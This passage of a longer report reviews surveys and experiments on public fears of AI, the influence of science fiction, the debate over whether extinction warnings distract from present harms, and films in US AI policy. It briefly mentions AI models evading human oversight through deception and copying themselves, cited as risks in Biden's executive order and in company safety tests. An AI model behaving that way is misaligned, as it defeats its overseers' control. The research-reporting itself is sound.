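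Respondents saw one sentence for each hope and fear, in random order and not marked as good or bad. They said whether they had heard the idea before, how they felt about it on a ten-point scale from concerned to excited, and how likely they thought it was. In the table, scores of 1 to 3 count as concern, and scores of 8 to 10 as excitement or as thinking the idea likely.

| Hope or fear | The idea respondents read | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
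|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | AI medicine might let us live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | We might become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Ease | Computers might do more everyday tasks for us | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | We might rely on machines too much, and they might replace humans in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
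| Gratification | AI might become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Alienation | We might prefer AI's company to people's | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Dominance | Smarter weapons might strengthen our military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Uprising | Computers might become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |

Uprising ranked behind obsolescence on every measure, but British respondents in this survey worried about powerful computers almost as much as about being replaced. Fewer expected an uprising to affect them personally, between 20% and 23% depending on age, against 33% to 40% for obsolescence.

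The survey's wording makes these results hard to interpret. The sentence for uprising is only that computers might become "more powerful than us", with no mention of revolt, hostility or loss of control, and many AI researchers would agree with it without having a film in mind. The sentence for obsolescence combines jobs, friendship and dependence on machines, and Cave and colleagues admit that they blurred it with alienation by mistake. So the 30% who thought an uprising likely did not necessarily expect Skynet, and the 51% concerned about obsolescence were not all worried about their jobs.

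In the survey, men were more likely than women to have heard of the uprising idea (48% against 39%), and people in the higher social grades were more likely to have heard of it than those in the lower grades (47% against 39%). Cave and colleagues had expected people in the lower grades to know it well, because tabloids so often put a picture of a Terminator above their AI stories. Perhaps those pictures spread the idea less than critics assumed, or perhaps readers knew the picture but did not connect it with the survey's sentence about computers becoming powerful.

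Many respondents worried about people as much as about machines. About 62% said they could not influence how AI develops, and those who explained why blamed companies that go ahead regardless, scientists who never listen, and politicians. One respondent called governments "too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence". These answers also express a fear that something is out of control, in this case the industry.

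### What people say in their own words

Before they saw any of the eight sentences, 622 respondents described AI as they would to a friend. About 42% gave a plausible account of computers that think, learn or make decisions. A quarter (156 people) mentioned robots. Nearly 8% expressed anxiety, although the question asked only for a description, and 36 people wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy".

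Only 14 people mentioned fiction. The film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* came up six times, perhaps because its title contains the term they were explaining, and *The Terminator* came up twice. On this evidence, very few people in Britain think of HAL or Skynet when they hear "artificial intelligence".

Yet most of Vicsek and Pinter's Budapest students brought up science fiction without prompting. The tasks explain much of the difference. The British respondents typed a short definition, while the students talked for half an hour to an hour and had to imagine a very bad future. People seem to draw on the films when they need a story rather than a definition.

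The association between AI and robots is harder to explain. In a Texas survey, 37% of respondents chose a word for robots or androids when asked to describe AI in one word, and in a Polish survey 62% agreed that AI reminded them of robots. Films are an obvious source, since they usually give AI a body, but the association could also come from the overlap between robotics and AI as fields, or from factory robots, which were in use long before most people had used a chatbot. Cave and colleagues think the confusion matters whatever its source, because someone who pictures a robot is more likely to worry about an armed machine than about a biased algorithm.

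### Whether viewers of science fiction are more afraid

If the films frighten people, those who watch the most of them, or believe them, should be the most frightened. Nader, Toprac and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin tested this in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), using a survey of 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020. The answers were much milder than the films. From a list of things that AI might be able to do, 624 people ticked replacing human jobs, 532 ticked surveilling people and 228, about 19%, ticked taking over the world. Almost half were optimistic about the future of AI and a fifth were pessimistic.

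Nader and colleagues then looked for links with entertainment. They found no difference in how many people thought AI could take over the world between those who said they got information about AI from films, television and games and those who did not. They did find differences between people who thought entertainment showed AI realistically and people who thought it did not. The following percentages are calculated from their published counts.

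| Belief about real AI | Thought entertainment realistic (455 people) | Thought it unrealistic (175 people) |
|---|---|---|
| It could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| It could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| It could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| Optimistic about its future, among those who took a side | 83% | 64% |

People who found the films realistic were therefore somewhat more likely to expect apocalyptic robots, but the result is weak. Chance could easily produce a five-point gap between groups of this size. Nader and colleagues report a statistically significant link, but it seems to depend on the many people who had no view on realism, who were the least likely to expect a takeover.

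The other rows have larger gaps. People who believed the films were more optimistic about AI and less likely to say that it could take jobs or watch people. But people who got their information from entertainment were more likely than others to say that AI could do these things, much like people who got it from the news. The first result looks as if the dramatic danger distracts people from the ordinary ones. Nader and colleagues suggest something similar, because films deal with destruction and romance while the news deals with jobs and privacy, but the second result counts against this explanation.

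In one of the focus groups that preceded the survey, researchers showed clips from *Terminator 2* and explained what Skynet was. One participant then rejected the film's plot and described a real concern better than the film does. This person thought a doomsday was more likely to come from an AI that was very clever in one way and "extremely stupid in another way", and that turned the world to ash while trying to optimise some product. This supports the legibility claim, but only for one person at a university, and people with no interest in the subject might not have made the same correction.

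Other surveys have found that people who watch science fiction view AI more favorably than people who don't. UDaily's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* reports a March 2020 survey of 1,900 Americans that a University of Delaware team oversaw. Among frequent viewers of science fiction, 67% wanted more done to develop AI, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch it. Frequent viewers were also more likely to think that AI would do more good than harm. Paul Brewer, who worked on the survey, found this "particularly fascinating" because the films so often show AI as a threat.

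The Polish survey had a similar result. *Visions of AI in Popular Culture* (Bieńko, Cegliński et al., 2023), a report by students at SWPS University in Warsaw, includes the results of 1,008 face-to-face interviews that the polling company Ipsos conducted in May 2023. About 30% of respondents said they learned about AI from science fiction films and series. Of these, 24% had a negative attitude to AI, compared with 33% of the whole sample.

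The pattern extends to hypothetical technologies. In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 Americans, people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of technology for uploading human minds to computers, even though *Black Mirror* has shown uploaded minds imprisoned as servants. Viewers who became absorbed in the stories were also more supportive of making other planets habitable. In another American survey, about AI image generators, people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI art and more likely to believe that the generators would take artists' jobs. Frequent viewers may have more opinions, both favourable and unfavourable, about technology of every kind.

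Young and Carpenter's survey found the reverse for autonomous weapons, which the biggest fans opposed more than other people did. Both results can be true because a question about "developing AI" covers medical software and voice assistants, whereas a question about machines that choose whom to kill describes what the villains in the films do.

### Which comes first

These findings are all correlations, so none of them establishes the direction of influence. The Texas result, for example, could arise because people who already expect a takeover are more inclined to call *The Terminator* realistic.

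The link between watching films about AI and viewing it favourably also has several possible explanations. Films may make people comfortable with AI. Bieńko and colleagues explain the Polish figures this way, saying that films help to "tame the new tool" and make viewers feel they have got to know it. Or people who like technology may choose films about it. Education might also explain the link, because the share of Poles who learned about AI from films rose with education, and attitudes to AI varied with education too. In Texas, younger, better educated and male respondents were more optimistic. Science fiction has long aimed at young men, so a link between viewing and optimism might reflect the viewers' age and sex.

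Older assumptions may lie behind both the films and the fears. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (2021), a brief for American campaigners, attributes the public's confusion about AI partly to talk of "robots taking over" and partly to deeply held assumptions about intelligence, humanity and technology. If audiences already believe that anything intelligent will want power, screenwriters will write for that belief, and surveys will find a link between the belief and the films even if the films did not cause it.

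Asking people directly whether fiction has shaped their views doesn't settle the matter either. In *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Santos, Silva and colleagues (2023) asked 121 people whether science fiction had influenced their views of AI. All but eight said it had, though only 16 called the influence extreme. The researchers recruited first on Reddit, including in forums for science fiction and AI, and then among their own contacts. A third of the respondents had doctorates. Influence also doesn't have to mean agreement. A few of the Budapest students told Vicsek and Pinter that the films' relentless negativity had pushed them towards a more positive view.

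Panel surveys, which question the same people more than once, are more informative because they can test whether viewing predicts a later change of opinion. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2020 follow-up with respondents to the Delaware survey. Following technology news predicted a change in support for AI. Watching science fiction predicted a change only in combination with other habits, such as following the news or talking about technology. Brewer and colleagues had expected a similar result, because they theorized that viewers use the news's interpretation of AI to decide which of the many screen AIs, from Skynet to the helpful Data of *Star Trek*, is relevant. At the time, more news coverage presented AI as progress than as a danger.

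A panel survey can show whether people's media habits came before their change in views, but unmeasured differences between people could still explain the change. Those who follow technology news and watch science fiction may have been about to change their minds anyway, as the pandemic moved more of their lives online.

### Experiments with films and pictures

Random assignment deals with both problems. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length science fiction films from 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory makes friends with the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about a man who says he is building a time machine, has no robots. Afterwards the students answered questions about human-shaped robots that care for the elderly, and answered them again online about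 two weeks later.

Students who had seen *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what such robots might do, by a full point on a five-point scale. The effect had hardly faded after two weeks. But they were no more willing to use a robot than the students who had seen the other film. The average difference in willingness was less than a fifth of a point, well within what chance would produce.

Appel and colleagues put more emphasis on an indirect effect, in which the film gave students a clearer idea of the robots. Students with a clearer idea tended to feel that using one would fit their principles, and those who felt that way were more willing to use one. This indirect effect was statistically significant, but only the step from the film to the clearer idea rests on random assignment. The later steps are correlations between the students' answers, so, as with the surveys, they do not show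 which influenced which. The researchers suggest that a clearer idea of a technology might also put some people off it, which would explain why average willingness barely changed.

The experiment supports half of the legibility claim. One film gave people a lasting, concrete idea of an unfamiliar technology, though not necessarily an accurate one. It provides little evidence about fear, because the robot in the film is kind. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a story in which a new technology punishes human arrogance might have had the opposite effect, and a sample of 56 students is too small to detect a modest change of attitude in either direction.

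They also describe two experiments. In one, people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read an information leaflet about it. In the other, readers used facts from a fantastical story to answer questions about the real world, but less often than when the story had an ordinary setting. Audiences may therefore apply some of what they see in a film about the distant future to the real world, but less than they would from a film with an ordinary setting.

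The Delaware team's 2020 survey included an experiment with frightening images, which comes close to the test of Terminator pictures missing from Obozintsev's design. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) gave 1,936 Americans a definition of AI. Some also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, while others read that it brought many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Some read both statements, and some read neither. Separately, the researchers randomly assigned each person to see no picture, an Amazon speaker and the Siri logo, two friendly-looking real robots, or the Skynet logo with a Terminator and Ultron, the murderous AI of an *Avengers* film. Everyone then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it.

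The pictures alone made no detectable difference. Support for AI was about the same among people who saw a picture of the Terminator, a picture of Siri or no picture. The statements had a slight effect. On a scale from 0 to 4, average support was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the alarming one. Neither group differed clearly from people who read no statement.

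Pictures and words did have an effect in combination. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who read about the end of humanity and saw Skynet and Ultron, and highest (2.70) among those who read the hopeful sentence and saw Siri and the Amazon speaker. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may not know what to conclude from a picture without text to explain it. If so, a picture of the Terminator probably does little harm above a cheerful article about medical scans, but it reinforces a warning about extinction.

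The effect is small, and it comes from seeing a picture once in an online questionnaire. Bingaman and colleagues did not test whether it lasts or builds up over years of seeing such pictures, which is what concerns critics of the press.

### Friendlier fiction in Japan and China

People often attribute greater optimism about AI in Japan or China to the stories told there. This explanation is attractive because those countries seem to offer a population that did not grow up with the Terminator, which the surveys in Britain, Poland and the United States lack. The Royal Society's report gave the explanation some support by contrasting Western and Japanese fiction.

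Cave and colleagues mention that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive than Westerners about the idea of AI as a friend. In Britain, 30% were concerned by the prospect of a perfect artificial friend and only 11% were excited. This doesn't establish that people in Japan are less afraid of a takeover, because someone can like the idea of a robot friend and still worry about losing control of a military computer. And since the same difference appears in South Korea, anyone who attributes it to Japanese characters such as Doraemon would have to show that Koreans have absorbed similar stories.

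Asian audiences have probably seen Western stories about AI too. Vicsek and Pinter cite research in several countries that found Western influence on science fiction about AI worldwide, though certain Asian countries had more distinct local traditions. Japanese viewers are likely to know both Western and Japanese fictional robots.

Results within single countries make the explanation even less likely. American and Polish viewers of science fiction, who have presumably seen many films about murderous computers, are more favourable to AI than their compatriots. If watching such films doesn't make Americans more hostile to AI, a shortage of them is a poor explanation for milder opinions elsewhere. However, a culture's overall stock of stories could still affect opinion even if one person's viewing does not.

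The Budapest students struggled to describe good futures. They mostly imagined machines doing household chores, and their only explicit examples from fiction were *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. One student thought that without positive utopias people would "just keep going blindly into a techno-optimistic future". The students' difficulty suggests a better version of the claim, which is that friendlier stories might help Japanese students picture a good life with machines without making them any less afraid of a bad one.

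Testing any of this would mean asking the same questions in several countries and recording what people watch. Cave and colleagues warn against applying their British results elsewhere, and their eight ideas come from Western stories, so those ideas might miss hopes and fears that matter more in Japan. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* draws mainly on surveys and other studies from North America and Europe. Claims about China need evidence about Chinese audiences, since what is true of Japanese comics may not be true there. Economic growth, trust in government and experience of the technology could all affect optimism about AI, and they differ between countries at least as much as the fiction does.

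### Fear as people began to use AI

Most of these surveys date from before ChatGPT, when few people had knowingly used an AI system more capable than a voice assistant. Vicsek and Pinter conducted half their interviews in 2021 and 2022 and the other half between October 2024 and February 2025, with different students each time. In the earlier interviews, students often relied mainly on science fiction to think about AI's future. Several had used Siri but did not count it as real AI. In the later interviews, many students had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they relied less on films and more on their own experience with the tools. Their worries were more often about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions.

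Experience convinced some students that the films were exaggerated, but it made the films more believable to others, who reasoned that if a program could already talk so fluently, something much more powerful might follow. The comparison rests on 30 students in each period, all from universities in one city, so it is better evidence of how people reason than of how many hold each view.

Many Poles still feared losing control of AI six months after ChatGPT's release. In the Ipsos survey of May 2023, people worried most about AI taking human form (48%), becoming independent of humans (47%) and forming close relationships with people (45%), according to SWPS University. All three are standard film plots, and respondents chose them from a list the interviewers supplied. Yet 60% of the same respondents called AI just a tool in human hands. Many people evidently dislike the idea of an independent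 machine but don't believe they already face one.

Nowina Konopka cites a June 2023 poll in which Poles most often knew the term AI from television and the internet, followed by science fiction films and YouTube, which were level. Poland Insight's *Artificial Intelligence mainly arouses curiosity and fear among Poles* describes another poll, in which 39% said they mainly felt fear about AI. They named improper use of AI, loss of control over it and a smaller role for people at work. The first and last of these fears are about what criminals and employers might do with a system that works as intended. Only 11% used AI tools in their jobs.

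Many Europeans are undecided about AI. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports on a survey in nine countries. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% of respondents were neutral about AI's merits or didn't know. People who used the technology saw its benefits and wanted rules for it, not a ban. Men were more positive than women in all nine countries, and Social Europe suggests a present-day reason: women suffer most from deepfakes and harassment with AI tools. The uprising story is unlikely to explain the gap, since men in Britain knew it better than women did.

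These polls asked different questions, so they can't show whether fear of catastrophe has risen or fallen. They do suggest that it has persisted alongside more ordinary worries as people have started to use AI. Familiarity probably makes people a little more favorable to AI. In the Delaware survey, 63% of people who used a voice assistant supported developing AI, against 51% of those who didn't, though people who already liked AI were presumably quicker to buy one.

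Vicsek and Pinter still think the films do harm, though less directly than by causing fear. Most of the students placed the worst scenarios 100 to 200 years away and felt no urgency about them, while nearer problems such as biased algorithms had no equally vivid story attached. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that dramatic but remote risks drew the students' attention away from problems that people could act on now. Their interviews give only limited support for this, because they had asked the students to imagine a very negative future, whether or not it was likely, and a biased loan decision is an unlikely answer to that request. An experiment would be needed to test whether vivid talk of catastrophe makes people care less about present harms.

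## Experiments on whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Vicsek and Pinter suspected that remote, dramatic risks had drawn their students' attention away from nearer problems. Critics of the AI industry say the same about politicians and journalists, and in 2023 this became a public quarrel. That March, an open letter signed by Elon Musk and others called for a pause in AI development. In May, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The critics replied that such warnings distract people from the harm AI already does.

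### The distraction argument

The best-known version of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is an editorial that Nature published on 29 June 2023. The editors compared such talk to a "magician's sleight of hand". They wrote that debates on present harms were "being starved of oxygen", although biased algorithms could deny people welfare benefits, medical care or asylum, and autocratic governments were already using facial recognition to oppress their citizens. They argued that technology companies benefit from talk of extinction because governments that imagine an all-powerful machine compete to have it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. In their view, it also lets executives and technologists dominate the conversation, while the people AI is harming have less say.

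Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had objected within days to the March letter, which cited a 2021 paper they had written with two colleagues on the dangers of large language models. In a joint reply, quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In a passage reproduced by Axbom (2023), they call it "dangerous to distract ourselves" with fantasies of utopia or apocalypse. The summary in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* traces present harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", whereas a rogue-computer story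 blames the machine.

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna addressed the argument to regulators in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software and housing discrimination, and accused corporate laboratories of directing regulators' attention to "imaginary scenarios" instead.

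Several critics say that the warnings work because audiences know the films. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, asked readers to recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, writes that technologists who speak earnestly of thinking machines draw on their audiences' familiarity with science fiction. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, accuses executives of relying more on images from *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* than on facts, and thinks politicians and journalists probably found this "more relatable than statistical biases". He comes close to conceding the legibility claim, since he thinks the story does make a risk easy to grasp and that companies exploit this.

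The complaint is older than ChatGPT. In interviews published in 2022 as *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one academic said the vivid scenarios in books on superintelligence were very easy to talk about, but this didn't make them the greatest risk.

### Replies to the argument

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the distraction argument into four supposed effects of talk about extinction: hype and investment increase, executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, companies steer public discussion towards the future, and politicians legislate for the future. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

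Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing risks down, as tobacco companies did. On legislation, they point out that Joe Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, and that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes while vetoing one about catastrophic risk. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but accept that some priorities do compete. For example, removing biased material from training data might greatly reduce present harms but do little to prevent extinction.

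They are right that the critics have shown little evidence of cause and effect, but their own examples show only that governments did not ignore present harms. Those harms might have received more attention if nobody had been discussing extinction. Risto Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the March letter.

Other replies accept that attention is limited. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that fixing AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction, so time spent on one isn't taken from the other. *Big bang, low bar* answers Nature's editors with the risk-management principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. By contrast, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that executives who thought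 their next systems might kill everyone should shut down their data centres.

These positions differ mainly over how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it could come. Someone who thinks the chance is near zero will see any time spent on it as a distraction, and surveys of public concern can't show whether that view is right. The claim that warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms is easier to test.

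### Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments in 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and allowed each person to take part in only one experiment. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They balanced the samples by ideology and gender, and registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

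The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Another read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across groups.

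Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures:

- Capability: how likely AI is to cause the problem or be capable of causing it.
- Likelihood: how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- Impact: how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

Study 1 used the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that the question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those separately in Study 2 and used all three measures in Study 3. The table shows the effect of reading the headlines about existential risk.

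| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
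| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its P value is below 0.05. Researchers who test dozens of hypotheses will find some large differences by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values upwards.

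The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of immediate risks, which would have fallen if the headlines had distracted people, rose in six of the seven estimates, though only the increase in Study 1 is clearly distinguishable from chance.

The exception is the 0.42-point drop in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened. The critics would predict this drop, but it just misses significance after the adjustment. Study 3, which was partly meant to replicate the earlier studies, did not find it. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the effect in Study 3 between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, which excludes a drop as large as the one in Study 2. But Study 3 had no British participants, and it asked everyone to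 rate every statement, whereas people in Study 2 rated one of each kind. The drop may have been due to chance, or it may depend on the country or the format.

In Study 3, all four groups thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. An earlier British survey by Cave and colleagues found a similar order of concern.

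### Why one concern can rise without the other falling

The questionnaire didn't make participants choose between risks. Someone who has just read about an earthquake has no reason to think burglary less common, and can rate both as serious. Warnings about AI may even raise concern about both extinction and present harms. A headline about AI ending civilisation implies that AI is powerful, and a powerful AI could also spread misinformation and replace workers. Both capability ratings rose in Study 1, which fits this explanation, although the second increase was weaker in Study 3.

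Attention, by contrast, is limited. A voter with time to write one letter to a representative has to choose a subject, and so does a committee with one free afternoon. Studies 1 and 2 included some questions closer to this kind of choice, such as rankings of risks and a petition for responsible AI development, but Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction hypothesis with the three ratings. Hoes stated the conclusion modestly in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

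The experiments also tested only headlines, which take seconds to read. A film follows characters for two hours and, as Appel and colleagues found, can leave an impression that lasts for weeks. As in the earlier experiments, the control group had presumably also grown up with stories like *The Terminator*. The result is strong evidence against the idea that news about extinction quickly makes readers indifferent to present harms, but only weak evidence against a slow effect of fiction.

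A message test by campaigners suggests that talk of extinction may not absorb much energy. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested different warnings about AI on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children mobilised people most, and warnings about existential risk least. The paper's explanations include that people avoid thinking about death and see no connection between extinction and their own lives. The result is awkward for both sides of the debate, since it implies that talk of extinction does little to distract people from present harms or to rally them.

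### What lawmakers and the press spent their time on

Newspaper space and parliamentary time are limited, so any crowding-out of present harms by talk of extinction should be easier to see there than in a questionnaire. In the press, extinction has been a minor subject. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, a study of news in 27 countries, classed about 3.5% of identified risks as existential and 31% as societal.

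*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) measures what members of 33 parliaments talked about between 2023 and 2026. Speeches on AI rose from 1.06% to 1.70% of substantive debate, and the share of those speeches connected with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%, so speeches on AI and work went from about 0.2% of all substantive debate to just under 0.6%. The extinction warnings of 2023 evidently didn't stop members from turning to jobs. But jobs are only one present concern, and these figures don't show whether members also discussed discrimination or surveillance.

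American state legislatures seem, if anything, to pay less attention to catastrophe than researchers do. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by state AI committees with academic papers on AI risks, mainly from the field of human–computer interaction. Misinformation appeared in 44% of the reports and 46% of the relevant papers, and overreliance on AI appeared in 27% and 32%, respectively. The committees significantly underemphasised unlikely but severe scenarios. Neither comparison can show what lawmakers would have discussed without warnings of extinction, but both make it hard to argue that the topic has taken over their agendas.

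*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is the main evidence on the other side. It examines transcripts of the US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, where ten of the 16 witnesses came from industry, and concludes that talk of the future sidelined current harms, such as automated scams that target older Americans. But the talk it describes was largely about benefits. Witnesses promised cures for cancer and help with climate change, and Stuart Russell, the computer scientist behind *Slaughterbots*, estimated the technology's cash value at $14 quadrillion or more. The paper therefore supports the warning by Gebru, Bender and their colleagues about utopias better than their warning about apocalypse. The hearings suggest that optimistic talk about the future can also distract senators from present harms.

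Kayser-Bril notes that European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023, he writes, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen took up the extinction warning and praised voluntary rules in the same speech, and she later pushed to weaken the AI Act. The order of events fits his theory, but companies and governments also had ordinary commercial reasons for wanting lighter rules, and he admits that he doesn't know of any agreed strategy.

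Some policymakers have accepted the distraction argument. In 2024 a House of Lords committee said that concerns about threats to human existence were exaggerated and must not distract from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the committee's view and adds that even the usual lists of immediate harms neglect poorer countries. Brookings, a Washington think tank, observed that the Paris AI summit of 2025 had moved away from existential risk, and approved of the shift because resources were increasingly limited. Brookings was assuming that the two concerns compete for officials' time, regardless of how talk of extinction affects public worry about present harms.

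In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The first responses in Washington were calls for regulation, although if Nature's editors were right, the publicity should have weakened the case for regulating the companies. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Representative Lori Trahan used the warning to promote the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill to oversee advanced models, and that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Even Cheng (2026), who thought the extinction debate missed the point, wanted closer oversight of the companies that build the models, as Trahan did, in *'Will AI Kill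 Us All?' Is the Wrong Question to Ask*.

But a bill on advanced models would do little for someone denied a welfare payment because of a crude algorithm. Hanna and Bender were always partly concerned with which harms regulators choose to work on, and a law that constrains the largest companies could still leave harms like this one unaddressed.

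## Films in American lawmaking, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, the White House, California and Congress each had to decide how tightly to constrain the companies that build the largest AI models, and films came up each time. Some people mentioned them as a warning, others used "science fiction" as an insult, and the press gave one film part of the credit for a presidential order.

### Biden and the Entity

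Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required federal agencies to write standards for AI and the companies developing the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report published that morning, mentions that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* during a weekend at Camp David. The film's villain is the Entity, a rogue AI that sinks a submarine with its crew aboard in the opening minutes.

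Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, watched the film with Biden. Reed told the reporters that if Biden had not been concerned about AI before, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Two days later Fortune (2023), which had also carried the Associated Press report, wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" the order. Reed's remark implies only that the film added to worries Biden already had.

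Biden was discussing AI with outside groups before *Dead Reckoning* opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023. In June he met civil society groups in a San Francisco hotel to discuss AI and told them to take as long as they needed. According to the text published by the White House, his executive order on AI builds on earlier work, including the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a February 2023 order on racial equity. Before he signed it, his science advisers and his Cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings.

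Boak and O'Brien also link parts of the order to specific experiences of Biden's, but they don't link any part to the film. He had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech. The reporters say the prospect of false images and sounds led him to prioritize labelling AI-generated content. He also thought the government had acted too late on social media. Unions and civil rights groups were pressing him to deal with present harms, the EU was finishing its AI Act, and Britain was about to host a summit on AI safety.

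One provision of the order concerned "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. It gave three examples of how they might do so: by helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, by enabling powerful cyberattacks, or by evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. The last example does describe the Entity, the film's AI, fairly well.

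But officials had a more direct source than the film. In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models for several dangers, including whether the models could copy themselves, and the order then required companies to report the results of such tests. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had recommended the same kind of test to the Senate in May, two months before the film opened.

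In Kaplan's account, Ronald Reagan's question about *WarGames* led to an answer from the Pentagon and a chain of memos. Reed describes nothing comparable after Biden watched a film at Camp David. That film may have made Biden more impatient, which would be hard to detect, but it is not needed to explain why he signed an order or what the order contained.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in a 2026 order are similar to those in the revoked one. The 2026 order expands voluntary government oversight of the most advanced models but does not require a licence.

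### The Altman hearing

Altman had given his advice on 16 May 2023, at the first of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official transcript, covers almost three hours of questions to Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry.

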